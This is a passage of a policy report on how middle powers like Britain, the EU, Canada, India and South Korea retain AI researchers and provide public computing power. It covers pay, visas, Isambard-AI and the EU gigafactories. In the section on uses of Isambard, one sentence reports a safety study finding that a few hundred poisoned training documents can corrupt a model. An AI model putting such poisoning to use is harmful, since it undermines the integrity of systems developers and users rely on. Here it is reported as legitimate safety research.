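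Uncertainty probably does more harm than the risk of a deal being blocked. In the government's consultation, 78% of respondents said they understood what made a call-in or final order more likely, but only 36 people and organisations answered the online questions, and law firms were the largest group. RUSI's commentary argues that investors still can't easily predict which capabilities the new government will decide Britain must control.

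Delay is the easiest drawback of a review to measure. An ordinary deal takes about 41 working days to clear, or roughly eight weeks, and a healthy company can usually plan for that. A start-up with four months' cash left may not survive a review that lasts nearly six months. If ministers call in its sale, they may need to find it a loan or another investor while they decide.

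## What keeps AI researchers in a country?

A government can block the sale of an AI lab, but it can't stop the lab's researchers from resigning. Researchers usually leave for a better job, and American companies offer the best pay and the most computing power. Visa rules also matter, but less. US visa restrictions since 2025 seem to have affected students and university staff more than the people who build frontier models.

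### Who stays and who leaves

Studies of this question differ in whom they count. The Carnegie Endowment and The Economist both treat NeurIPS 2025 authors as the "top" researchers. *Talent in, Talent out* (2026), by the Berlin think tank Interface, covers a much wider group of people whose online professional profiles show AI-related work or a clear interest in AI.

| Study | Sample | Main result |
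| --- | --- | --- |
| Carnegie Endowment | More than 10,000 NeurIPS authors, 40% of the total | The United States employs 89% of the researchers who took their first degree there, South Korea 77%, China 69% and Europe 60% |
| The Economist | Almost 4,000 authors of 600 randomly chosen NeurIPS papers | 68% of authors with a first degree from China now stay there, up from about a third in 2019 |
| Interface | 1.6 million people, April 2024 to September 2025 | More people moved from the United States to Europe than the other way, for the first time in the data |

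Carnegie's figures are the best guide to the people who might work in a frontier lab. Europe loses two in five of the researchers it educates, while South Korea loses fewer than one in four. In Carnegie's sample, the United States gained a net 2,145 researchers and China lost a net 1,729.

Interface's result and Carnegie's can both be true because they measure different things. Europe may well be gaining software engineers while still losing researchers who write top papers. Carnegie compares where people studied with where they work now, so it includes moves from many years ago. Interface counts recent moves, and most of the people it follows don't build models. In Germany, only about 17,000 of the roughly 117,000 people it counts work directly on deep learning, the technique behind modern AI. Interface's data also misses most people in China, and the language model that sorted the profiles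 got only 80 of 100 test cases right.

Older counts of AI researchers, such as MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, are now mainly useful as history. In 2022, 46% of top researchers worked in the United States and 27% in China, but China now has more of them than the United States.

China has built its AI research workforce mostly by keeping its graduates, and less by bringing emigrants home. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) checked which of 675 researchers sampled from the 2019 conference had since moved. Of the Chinese researchers who had been working in America, 87% were still there in 2025, according to The Economist. But the share of Chinese authors with a foreign graduate degree who had gone home rose from 12% in 2019 to 28% in 2025. The strongest Chinese labs may not need returnees. *US chases AI talent abroad as China strengthens its homegrown pipeline* (Hsiao, 2026) describes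 a Hoover Institution and Stanford study of frontier researchers in China who never trained, worked or published abroad.

### Pay

OpenAI's British subsidiary spent £258 million on its staff in 2025, according to *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026). It had 110 staff on average, so each cost about £2.3 million, almost twice as much as the year before. The total included £87 million of salaries and £168 million of shares, according to BriefTea's *OpenAI's 110 London staff got about £2.3m each last year*.

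The best figures for the United States come from *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026), which matched the publications of 42,000 AI researchers with official employment records. Its data ends in 2021, before the boom that followed ChatGPT, and its pay figures are in 2015 dollars.

| Employer | Britain | United States |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI lab or other company | About £2.3 million (average at OpenAI's British subsidiary, 2025) | $1.94 million (top 1% of AI researchers in industry, 2021) |
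| University | About £100,000 (typical professor) | $392,000 (top 1% of AI researchers in universities, 2021) |
| Civil service | Up to £145,000 (advertised technical posts at the AI Security Institute) | Just under $200,000 (top of the general federal scale) |

Including shares, an average OpenAI employee in London costs the company about 23 times what a professor earns. The shares can lose value, but salaries alone averaged about £790,000, nearly eight times a professor's pay. No British university or ministry can close that gap by adjusting its pay scales.

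Domestic AI companies also pay less than US employers. The average AI salary is $267,000 in the United States, $158,000 at Canada's Cohere and $127,000 at France's Mistral, according to Boston Consulting Group figures in BestHub's *Why the US AI Talent Edge Is Crumbling*.

Yet most academics stay despite the higher pay in industry. Akcigit and colleagues found that the share of American AI academics who moved to industry each year rose from 2.2% to 3.4% over the 2010s and early 2020s, while top industry pay rose sharply. At the higher rate, a department of 100 would lose three or four people a year, which is still a serious loss if they are the ones companies want most. About 70% of those who left were still in industry five years later.

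### Computing power and colleagues

The effect of pay is hard to separate from that of computing power because the companies with the most chips also tend to pay best. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a model design that works much better with more data and computing power. After that, the share of young academics moving to large, established companies each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while moves to other employers stayed flat. Akcigit and colleagues think the large companies' computing power helps to explain this. If they are right, a university with more chips could keep some researchers without matching the companies' pay. Chatham House lists access to data and computing power among the EU's ideas for retaining researchers.

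Good researchers attract other researchers. *Skilled and Mobile* (Zwetsloot, Kahn and colleagues, 2021) reports a 2019 survey of 524 researchers, 91% of whom considered a country's professional opportunities and environment important in deciding where to move. That category could include pay, equipment and colleagues, so the survey doesn't show which of them matters most. Majorities also mentioned lifestyle, the political climate and personal relationships.

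Companies recruit AI researchers early in their careers. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) compared researchers who had papers accepted by a leading conference with similar researchers who had papers rejected. Among students and postdocs, an acceptance raised the chance of joining one of the conference's corporate sponsors within three years by ten percentage points. A government that waits to make an offer until a researcher is a famous professor may therefore be several years too late.

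Even the largest companies can't keep all their researchers. Jeff Dean, who had worked at Google since 1999, left in August 2026 to found a company with several other top researchers, according to The Week's *Google* (2026). Google had plenty of money and chips, but it couldn't offer him his own company to run.

### Visas and American policy since 2025

Visas usually matter less than work when AI researchers choose a country. Just under half of the researchers in the 2019 survey said ease of immigration was important to that choice. According to CSET's *Immigration Pathways and Plans of AI Talent*, 60% of people with AI doctorates who had left the United States called job opportunities abroad extremely relevant to their decision, and 57% said the same of family obligations. In related research that Zwetsloot and colleagues cite, a third considered the US immigration system highly relevant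 to their decision to leave.

These surveys predate the current American restrictions. In September 2025 the Trump administration announced a $100,000 fee for H-1B visas, which employers use to bring in skilled foreigners. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that a year later it had proposed a new fee of $103,265. The administration has also cut science funding and tightened student visas. In June 2026 it briefly barred even Anthropic's foreign staff from the company's newest models.

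A frontier lab can easily afford the H-1B fee, since the average employee in OpenAI's London office costs about 30 times as much per year. But the fee is more than the $87,000 that AI researchers at American universities, including doctoral students, earned on average in 2021. So other countries have a better chance of recruiting young academics than of recruiting staff from the top labs.

Students have responded quickly, with new foreign enrolments at American universities falling by 17% in autumn 2025, according to AAU's *Scientific Talent in America* (2026). Many established researchers are considering leaving. In an Elsevier survey of all fields, reported in Chemistry World's *Researchers in the US much more likely to consider moving abroad*, 40% of researchers in the United States said they were considering a move abroad within two years, up 16 percentage points in three years.

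However, fewer people may move than say they are considering it. BCG's *Global Talent Mobility Is Slowing and Shifting* (2025) found that the United States' share of highly skilled migrants rose by 2.4 percentage points in the year to August 2025. That was after the first funding cuts but before the H-1B fee. Worldwide, highly skilled migration fell by 8.5%, partly because Canada and Britain had tightened their migration rules.

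*Where Will Tomorrow's AI Geniuses Go?* (Lang, Zhukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that even a small loss of researchers from the United States would be a large gain elsewhere. If 5% of the 1,810 lead authors whom The Economist counted in the United States moved to Canada, Canada's group of 140 would grow by almost two-thirds.

### Fast visas and relocation money

Britain's Global Talent visa lets researchers move there without a job offer if a recognised body, such as the Royal Society, endorses them. They can change jobs freely and apply to settle permanently after three years. In 2025 a single applicant paid about £6,000 in advance for a five-year visa, mostly as a surcharge for using the National Health Service. A family of four could pay more than £20,000, a large sum for a postdoc, though a frontier lab could easily cover it.

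Governments have also offered money to attract researchers. In June 2025 Britain announced a £54 million Global Talent Fund to help 12 universities and research institutions recruit from abroad. That December Canada announced a C$1.7 billion programme to bring in more than 1,000 researchers, from doctoral students to senior professors. The European Commission set aside €500 million over 2025 to 2027 for its Choose Europe for Science programme, and the European Research Council (ERC) raised the extra money available to grant winners who move to Europe from €1 million to €2 million.

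The clearest result so far is a rise in applications. AlgeriaTech's *The Numbers That Signal a Talent Exodus*, citing Nature, reports that applications from US-based researchers for early-career ERC grants rose from 60 in the 2024 round to 169 in the 2026 round. For senior grants, they rose from 23 to 114. These figures cover all sciences, and many applicants will not win a grant. Interface's data on moves to Europe ends in September 2025, four months after the Commission launched its programme, so the programme can't explain many of those moves.

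France shows that a welcoming visa isn't enough. It created a visa for technology start-ups in 2017 and has eased a tax on employers who hire from outside the EU. But in 2025 it issued 15.9% fewer long-term visas to salaried workers, a group that includes technology staff, and only 1.4% more to scientists and others in its skills and talent category. Interface links the country's trouble keeping AI staff to a shortage of finance. The Netherlands keeps foreign graduates at about twice the European average rate. It offers some skilled migrants a tax break, but its English-speaking workplaces may help just as much.

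### How far £54 million goes

Britain's Global Talent Fund aims to attract 60 to 80 researchers, including members of the leading scientists' teams. If it does, it will have £675,000 to £900,000 per person, or £135,000 to £180,000 a year over the five years the money is meant to last. This covers research costs as well as relocation.

OpenAI spends about £2.3 million a year on its average London employee, 13 to 17 times as much. The entire fund would pay for about 23 such employees for one year, or fewer than five for five years.

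The fund covers many fields besides AI, and a host university can add a salary on top. The funding might be decisive for a biologist choosing between Boston and Edinburgh, but it can attract someone with an offer from OpenAI only if they already want to be in a university.

### Canada's research chairs

In 2013 Geoffrey Hinton, a Toronto professor and later a Nobel laureate, sold a start-up to Google and joined the company with two of his graduate students. Four years later, Canada adopted a C$125 million AI strategy to stop more of its researchers from leaving. CIFAR, the research organisation that runs much of the strategy, has since appointed more than 100 researchers to chairs at universities linked to AI institutes in Edmonton, Montreal and Toronto. Each chair comes with several years of research money, and holders may also work part-time for a company.

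A research chair gives professors time for research and keeps them near students and colleagues, though it doesn't match a lab's pay. Zwetsloot and colleagues credit Canada's AI strategy with bringing well-known researchers to the country. It is harder to tell how many would have come or stayed anyway, since Hinton and Yoshua Bengio were already there to attract others. The chairs did little for graduates who wanted to join a company. Canada had few large domestic AI employers, as the failure of Element AI showed.

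### Share options

A start-up that can't match a large company's salary often offers share options, which let employees buy shares later at today's price. If the company does well, they may earn more than they would have at Google, though how much of that they keep depends on tax.

A highly paid employee who gains £200,000 on options in a British start-up would owe about £94,000 in income tax and national insurance at ordinary rates. Under Britain's Enterprise Management Incentives scheme, an employee who meets the conditions can instead pay capital gains tax at 18%, or £36,000. In 2024, Germany changed when tax is due, letting employees of more young companies wait until they sell their shares to pay it.

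Britain's tax scheme for employee share options suits small companies better than potential frontier labs. In April 2026 the government opened it to larger firms, but it still excludes companies with more than £120 million in gross assets. Ineffable Intelligence, a London lab, went far over that limit when it raised $1.1 billion. There is no good evidence yet that option taxes change where AI researchers live. Raising the limit for research-heavy companies would be one way to test whether they do.

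### Non-compete clauses

A non-compete clause bars employees from joining a rival for a set time after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind was enforcing such clauses on some of its UK staff for up to a year, on full pay. AI changes so quickly that a researcher who spends a year away may return with outdated knowledge.

Non-compete clauses may drive AI researchers abroad. California refuses to enforce them and since 2024 has declared them void even if they were signed elsewhere, so a British researcher bound by one may find it easier to join a rival in San Francisco than to found one in London. The economists Marx, Singh and Fleming found a similar effect between US states. After Michigan began enforcing non-competes in 1985, inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce them, and the most productive were especially likely to go.

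Ontario banned most non-compete agreements in 2021, with an exception for senior executives. In Britain, the previous government promised in 2023 to limit them to three months but never passed the law, and in November 2025 its successor consulted on options including a ban. A ban would cost the government little. DeepMind would lose some people sooner, but more of them could start companies in Britain.

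### China's limits on travel

China has gone further and restricted travel. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and founders to avoid visiting the United States. The Information reported that some DeepSeek staff had to hand over their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, officials stopped two founders of Manus from leaving the country while they reviewed its sale to Meta.

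Such limits can keep a team together for a while, and they make it harder for foreign companies to recruit its members in person. They probably also make people warier of coming. A Chinese researcher in California who is thinking of going home now has to consider whether they could leave again, and a founder has a reason to move abroad before the company attracts attention. Staff who can't travel also miss conferences and chances to work with foreigners.

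There is little direct evidence of these harms from the travel limits. More Chinese researchers had returned by 2025 than in 2019, but that count came too early to show the limits' effect. China has trouble attracting foreign researchers, however. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that China has created a visa for scientists and offered lucrative grants over the past two years. The travel limits may be one reason for the trouble, along with language and politics.

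A democracy that copied this policy would give up one of its advantages, because foreigners are more willing to settle in a country they can easily leave. Canada's constitution, for example, guarantees every citizen the right to leave.

### Foreign labs' local offices

American AI companies are expanding in several middle powers. In November 2026 Google announced that it would buy 6 Pancras Square in London (Alessi, 2026, *We’re expanding our London home in King's Cross*). The building is its former British headquarters (Shepherd, 2026, *Google snaps up former UK HQ amid AI-driven spike in rents*). Some people think such offices draw researchers away from local universities, while others think they keep people in the country who may later start companies there.

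There is solid evidence of an AI brain drain. Chatham House argues that the sale of DeepMind led to a steady flow of talent to the United States and, within Britain, out of universities. Miserocchi and colleagues found that five years after joining one of six large technology firms, researchers were publishing 57% less than those who had taken university posts. They estimate that the public loses about 1,050 AI papers a year as a result, though they treat that figure with caution. They also cite Gofman and Jin, who found that students founded fewer start-ups after companies hired away their AI professors.

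Universities also train the people who regulate AI. In *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, Frazier (2026) warns that as the labs hire professors and students, society could lose the expertise to govern what the labs build. This concern is especially serious for a country whose only frontier expertise is inside a foreign company.

The argument for hosting foreign companies' AI offices is that their staff have gone on to found or join domestic AI companies. Two of Mistral's three founders came from Meta's Paris lab, and the third had worked at Google DeepMind in Paris. Two of Cohere's founders had worked at Google's AI lab in Toronto. Joelle Pineau, who set up Meta's Montreal lab and later led its AI research worldwide, joined Cohere as chief AI officer in 2025. These people learned to train large models at a foreign company's expense, gaining experience that no French or Canadian university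 could have given them.

These are success stories, and nobody has counted the staff of such offices who moved to California or never founded anything. Still, Mistral and Cohere are the best-known model developers in their countries, so even a few founders can make a large difference. The benefit to the country depends on what each researcher would have done without the office. The country loses a teacher if the office hires a professor who would have stayed at the university, but if it hires a new graduate who would have moved to San Francisco, the country keeps someone who pays taxes, meets local colleagues and may one day start a company at home.

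However, high pay can work against this. A London start-up has to persuade people to leave jobs worth £2.3 million a year, often before their shares have fully vested. A non-compete clause makes that even harder.

Governments can help keep AI professors teaching in the country by making it easy for them to hold a university post and a company job at once. DeepMind opened its first lab outside the UK in Edmonton in 2017, led by three University of Alberta professors who kept their posts. When DeepMind closed the lab in 2023, Edmonton lost the lab's jobs, but the professors were still at the university to teach.

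## How much computing power can a government provide?

A university with more chips could probably keep some of the researchers it now loses to companies. Several governments buy or subsidise chips for people who can't afford their own. The largest public machines can handle most academic research and run models that someone else has trained, but they are far too small to train a frontier model. Britain's fastest would have to run nonstop for about seven years to match a training run that an American company completed in 2025.

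### What is running in late 2026

Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) is a group of supercomputers that researchers, companies and public bodies can use free of charge. Its first stage cost £250 million, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK’s compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). Nearly all its capacity is in one machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, which has 5,448 Nvidia chips. *Why Did Britain Spend $300 Million on a Single Computer?* (Olson, 2026) reports that the machine cost £225 million, and eeNews Europe's *UK switches on its AI supercomputer* reports that it draws 5 megawatts.

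The builders of Isambard-AI worked unusually fast, settling the design in early 2024 and admitting ordinary users in August 2025, according to the timeline in the University of Bristol's *Inside the UK’s most powerful AI supercomputer*. Scientific Computing World's *Isambard-AI marks first year with 1,000 research projects and major AI breakthroughs* reports that it had more than 4,000 users in its first year.

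Since then AIRR has hardly grown. In January 2025 the government promised to expand it twentyfold by 2030, and it plans to spend up to £2 billion on public compute by then. Yet the April 2026 chip counts in a minister's written answer to Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), were the same as those for July 2025. The main addition so far is Zenith in Cambridge, which entered service in August 2026. In October it replaced Dawn, an older Cambridge machine with 1,024 Intel chips, among the machines new AIRR applicants can request. The government spent £36 million to make the Cambridge centre six times as powerful, according to insideHPC's *UK Invests £36M in AMD-Powered Supercomputer at the Univ. of Cambridge* (2026). But AIRR shares Zenith with other users and has only 32 of its 72 nodes, according to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith quickstart*. Each node has eight AMD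 chips, so AIRR's share is 256 chips.

The government has announced £750 million for a bigger machine in Edinburgh, after scrapping £1.3 billion of earlier funding for that project and others, according to ITPro's *Inside Isambard-AI*. EPCC (2026), the Edinburgh centre that will run the machine, was still buying it in autumn 2026 and expects to open it to users in early 2028. Sunrise, a Cambridge-run machine for fusion research, was still under construction in June, according to ITPro's *The United Kingdom has the talent, research excellence and ambition*.

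The EU buys its supercomputers jointly with member states through a body called EuroHPC. Its best machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the same type as Isambard's and draws roughly 15 megawatts. JUPITER ranked fifth in the world in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). EuroHPC is also setting up 19 "AI factories", centres attached to supercomputers that give start-ups and small firms free help and computing time. In July, EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) listed a French machine, Alice Recoque, among those it had "already deployed", but in November EuroHPC said the machine would arrive in 2027.

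### The EU's gigafactories

The EU also wants up to seven much larger "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, funded by a total of €10 billion from governments and €20 billion from private investors (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*).

The sites may start much smaller than that. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) describes two categories of site. Up to four smaller sites need only match the capacity of Europe's most powerful AI factory when they open, but must later reach three times that capacity. Up to three larger sites may open with as much as twice the factory's capacity and must grow to at least four times. If JUPITER is the yardstick, a smaller site could open with 24,000 chips and stop at 72,000.

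EU funding also comes in two phases. In the first, the EU offers up to €100 million for each smaller site and €200 million for each larger one, for a total of up to €1 billion across all seven. The second phase would add €4 billion, and member states would match both sums. Most of this money depends on an EU budget that begins only in 2028, and Stan counts about €1 billion as committed.

EuroHPC JU has moved the deadline for gigafactory bids from 12 November 2026 to 3 December for the larger sites and 4 February 2027 for the smaller ones, because member states needed longer to approve their share of the money (*Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia*, 2026). The mid-2028 target for opening, reported in Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), now looks hard to meet.

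The groups of bidders are also still changing. Nokia, Telia and three other firms joined forces in November, according to *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory* (Stan, 2026). In December, a German news report (*Bericht*, 2026) said that Vodafone and Ionos had withdrawn from a bid by the construction company Hochtief.

### Canada, India and South Korea

Canada's sovereign compute strategy, announced in December 2024, offers up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million to encourage companies to build data centres, and up to C$300 million to help smaller firms pay for compute. The government gave no total number of chips, so the strategy is hard to compare with the others.

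The IndiaAI Mission began with a target of 10,000 chips and had more than 38,000 by the end of 2025. Private cloud companies own them, and the government pays part of the users' bills. South Korea bought about 13,000 Nvidia chips with its 2025 budget and had three domestic cloud companies install and run them. Roughly 10,000 are a newer type, more than twice as fast as Isambard's, so the whole purchase has nearly five times Isambard's computing power. In October 2025, Nvidia announced that it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea, but most are for Samsung, Hyundai and other companies.

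| Programme | Chips installed or bought | Public money | Further plans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Britain's AIRR | 5,448 Nvidia chips in Bristol and 256 AMD chips in Cambridge | £250 million for the first stage, £36 million for the Cambridge upgrade | Twenty times the 2025 capacity by 2030 |
| The EU's JUPITER | About 24,000 | About €500 million | A French machine in 2027, gigafactories from 2028 |
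| Canada's compute strategy | No total announced | C$2 billion | New public supercomputers |
| IndiaAI Mission | Over 38,000, privately owned | $1.25 billion, including much besides chips | 20,000 more chips, announced in February 2026 |
| South Korea's chip purchases | About 13,000 | 1.46 trillion won (about $1 billion) | About 50,000 Nvidia chips for public use |

### How large a model could Isambard train?

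The computing power used to train a model is the number of chips, times each chip's peak operations per second, times the share of that peak the chips achieve, times the length of the training run in seconds. The share is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from each other. For a large training run, 40% is a good result.

Isambard's designers planned for a peak of more than 21 exaflops, or 21 × 10^18 operations per second, according to STFC's *Isambard-AI* (2023). That is nearly 4 × 10^15 per chip, but it assumes very low-precision numbers and a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. Without the shortcut the speed halves, and at the higher precision more common in training it halves again, to about 10^15. If all of Isambard worked on one model for 90 days, or 7,776,000 seconds, the total would be:

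5,448 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000 ≈ 1.7 × 10^25 operations

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in March 2023, and that xAI used about 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in July 2025. Isambard could therefore perform nearly as many operations in three months as GPT-4's training took, but would need more than seven years to match Grok 4's. Developers rarely publish such figures for their newest models. If the largest training runs have kept growing four- or fivefold a year since Grok 4, as they had before it, one in late 2026 would take around 4 × 10^27 operations, more than 200 times what Isambard can do in three months.

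The gap in electrical power is similar. Colossus 2, the largest AI data centre operating in September 2026, had an estimated 946 megawatts for its computers, about 190 times Isambard's 5 megawatts. The gap in computing power is probably wider, because newer chips do more work per watt.

Even if Britain meets its 2030 expansion target, all of its AIRR machines together could not train Grok 4 in 90 days, since twenty Isambards could do only 3.4 × 10^26 operations in that time. A gigafactory with 100,000 chips, each two and a half times as fast as Isambard's, could do about 8 × 10^26 in the same period. That would be enough to train Grok 4, but at least three years late, and only if nobody else used the site during those 90 days. These estimates also exclude the many experiments a lab runs before choosing a design.

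A country can still train a useful model with less computing power. DeepSeek reported using 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, the base model for its January 2025 release, R1, on chips about as fast as Isambard's. Isambard could do the same training in three weeks if it used all its chips. But according to Cloutier and colleagues, nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

### What people use these machines for

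Adapting an existing model takes far less computing power than training one from scratch. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per weight for every token (a word or part of one). Training an open model with 70 billion weights on a further billion tokens would take about 4 × 10^20 operations, or about 300 hours on one of Isambard's chips. A hospital group could train a model this way to learn its own medical vocabulary. Cosine, a start-up that uses Isambard, is training a language model partly on British data and expects to offer it to banks, phone companies and weapons makers in early 2027. If an American company cut off a bank's service, the bank could run Cosine's model on its own servers.

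Much of the other work on Isambard has little to do with chatbots. Olson describes an Oxford project on personalised cancer vaccines and one at Imperial College London on an early blood test for Alzheimer's disease. The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* adds a project that uses cameras to spot illness in dairy cows. It also describes UK-LLM, which builds models for Welsh and other languages that the large developers neglect, including Cornish, which gave companies little commercial reason to pay for a model.

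The machine is also large enough for safety research. The AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute used it to show that an attacker needs to slip only a few hundred harmful documents into a model's training data to corrupt the model, far fewer than the researchers had expected. Experiments like this require training many small models in slightly different ways, and a public machine is better suited to that than to one enormous training run.

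Isambard could also run models for public services, and its operators are preparing to offer this. Each of its chips has 96 gigabytes of fast memory, so one copy of Kimi K3, at 2.8 terabytes, would need 30 chips. The whole machine could hold about 180 copies, or perhaps half that with room for users' documents and questions. That might serve a good part of the civil service, but it would leave no chips for the cancer researchers.

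### How governments share out the time

AIRR measures time in GPU hours, each being an hour's use of one AI chip. The research funding body UKRI handles the applications. UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers* describes a basic "Gateway" route that offers up to 10,000 GPU hours over three months, equivalent to fewer than five chips running day and night. Smaller companies can request 20,000 hours through another route, according to *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, an official guide updated in June 2026. A third route offered research teams up to 150,000 hours over six months, but it closed to applications in January.

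Officials judge Gateway applications on whether the project is a new use of AI, what it will produce and whether it supports government priorities, then sort them into three tiers. Top-tier projects get computing time first. If there isn't enough for all of them, officials draw lots, giving priority to people who have never used AIRR. Any time left over may go to the middle tier, again partly by lot. UKRI estimates that successful applicants get access about a month after applying. The lottery keeps the process quick, but it can turn away a very good project, whose leader must then apply again.

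Companies face an extra rule because free computing time is a subsidy. If a company is developing a product, the time it receives through Gateway may make up at most 45% of the project's cost for a small firm and 25% for a large one. If UKRI values a small firm's 10,000 hours at £20,000, for example, the project must cost at least £44,400, and the firm must cover the other £24,400 itself.

British officials have mostly awarded small amounts of computing time to many users, which suits people using it for the first time. India has made larger awards. It gave one start-up, Sarvam, about 4,100 chips for six months to build an Indian language model, around 120 times as many chip-hours as the largest award under AIRR's third route. A small award, such as five chips for three months, is welcome to a doctoral student but will rarely keep a researcher whom a frontier lab wants to hire, because the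 lab can offer thousands of chips.

### What the evaluations found

The consultants London Economics evaluated the first stage of AIRR for the British government and called the speed and efficiency of its construction "remarkable". They found that 43 universities had run 414 projects. About two-fifths of users said access had led to innovations, new products or new services. In a separate survey in May 2026, 87% of Isambard's users said they were doing work that would have been impossible without free access.

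These are users' own accounts, and people who get free computing time have a reason to praise it. A companion report estimates that British public spending on AI compute returns £6 for every £1. Isambard had been open for little more than a year, so that estimate must rest largely on future benefits. Officials could get better evidence from the lottery by comparing what the winners achieved with what losing applicants of similar merit achieved.

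London Economics found that AIRR had enough capacity to meet demand in the period it studied, although it saw signs of a shortage as the government's Sovereign AI fund began giving computing time to start-ups. The University of Bristol, however, says that every call for applications has attracted more requests than Isambard could meet. Both could be true if Isambard had idle time at first but each call offered only a fixed number of hours. Isambard now runs at over 90% of capacity.

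Forecasts of demand are much less reliable. The consultancy Technopolis estimates that demand for AI compute is now 33 to 40 billion GPU hours a year and will reach 1.1 trillion by 2031. It also estimates that national programmes meet about 15% of current British demand, but Isambard and Dawn together could supply at most 57 million hours a year, less than 0.2% of even the lower estimate of current demand. The 15% probably reflects who answered the survey, since Technopolis warns that users of national machines are likely to be over-represented. Demand is surely growing, but these figures are not a sound basis for deciding how many chips a government should buy.

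### Buying, renting and vouchers

Whether a government should buy a supercomputer depends mostly on how busy it can keep the chips. Isambard cost £225 million. Electricity and its 35 staff might add £14 million a year, assuming power at 25p per kilowatt-hour, roughly what British industry paid in 2023. The total over five years would be £295 million. If the chips are busy 90% of the time, an hour's use of one chip costs about £1.40.

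If a cloud company charged £2 an hour for a similar chip, the same hours would cost about £430 million, so buying is much cheaper. But renting would cost less if Isambard were busy less than about 62% of the time. Renting would also become more attractive if cloud prices fell as the chips aged. A research programme with steady demand should probably buy, whereas a ministry that needs a thousand chips for two months should rent.

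Owners also have to deal with ageing machines. In the year to November 2026, Isambard fell from 11th to 15th in the world supercomputer ranking, and Dawn from 92nd to 117th, as faster machines overtook them. A five-year-old chip can still train a model to recognise sick cows, for example. But newer chips do more work for the same electricity, and the largest open models may become too large for older chips. A customer who rents can move to new chips when the contract ends.

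With vouchers, the government pays part of a researcher's or company's bill and lets them choose the supplier. Canada's fund for smaller firms covers up to two-thirds of the cost of computing time from Canadian suppliers and half from foreign ones. India's similar subsidy brought the average price down to about 65 rupees an hour, less than a dollar. A voucher scheme can start quickly because the government doesn't have to build anything. But if chips are scarce, the extra money may just push up prices, and the government owns no computers when the scheme ends.

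The gigafactories combine some features of buying and renting. Private companies will build and own them, and the EU and member states will commit to buying computing time. This commitment makes it easier for the builders to borrow, and governments don't have to own ageing chips. But the sites may never reach full size if investors decide there are too few other customers.

Owning the machine gives a government the most control over who uses it, even if the chips are American. If a foreign company cut off a model that hospitals relied on, ministers could interrupt research on Isambard and run an open model there instead. A voucher wouldn't let them do this, and rented chips would only if the contract gave the government priority when every other customer also wanted more capacity.

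### Electricity and the grid

At 25p per kilowatt-hour, Isambard's electricity costs about £11 million a year. At American industrial prices, which were about a quarter of British ones in 2023, it would cost less than £3 million. The difference is large for a university but small compared with the £225 million the machine cost. Bristol pays extra to run it entirely on renewable power.

Electricity matters more for large sites, mainly because they need a grid connection. At Isambard's rate of about 0.9 kilowatts per chip, a gigafactory with 100,000 chips would need 92 megawatts, and many newer chips draw more. A grid operator may need to build new lines and substations to supply that much. In Ireland, data centres used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, and by then the grid operator had almost stopped connecting new ones around Dublin. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy found that delay costs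 a data centre more than expensive power does. This applies to public machines as well, because their chips also age while they wait in a warehouse for a connection.

A government can reduce this delay by choosing sites with spare power, such as former factories or power stations, and by applying for the connection before it orders any chips. It can also split its machines among several sites, which works well for many small research projects but less well for training one large model, because the chips must constantly exchange results.

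When Bristol's Isambard supercomputer opened, its director, Simon McIntosh-Smith, expected to have 30 megawatts of power within a few years. By December 2026, his team had secured access to 50 megawatts, ten times the present machine's supply, for a successor in the field opposite. At the present machine's power per chip, that would run about 54,000 chips. The team is still asking the government for the money to buy them.

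## Who controls a data centre that depends on foreign chips or a foreign owner?

Isambard-AI is in Bristol and a British university runs it, but its chips are American. Many AI data centres outside the United States rely on American companies to run them as well as to supply their chips. An operator can shut out a customer within minutes, while a ban on new chips may take years to have much effect.

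### Territory, operator and chips

*人工智能计算主权* ("AI compute sovereignty"), by Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, separates control over data centres into three levels: how much AI compute is on a country's territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies that supply the chips. A government can tax, inspect and regulate a data centre on its soil. But the operator decides which customers may use the machines, and the operator's home government can give it orders. The chip supplier and its government decide whether the operator can buy more chips.

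The researchers studied nine public cloud companies, three American (Amazon, Google and Microsoft), three Chinese and three European, which together have about 70% of the world market. They used the companies' websites to record which AI chips customers could rent in each "cloud region", a cluster of large, connected data centres. They found 225 regions, 132 of them with AI chips, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*. Those 132 were in 33 countries, nine of which had only chips suited to running models, not training them. The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded* gives the count by operator.

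| Cloud regions with AI chips | United States | China | Europe | Elsewhere |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On the territory | 26 | 22 | 27 (EU only) | 57 |
| Run by companies from there | 87 | 39 | 6 | None in the sample |

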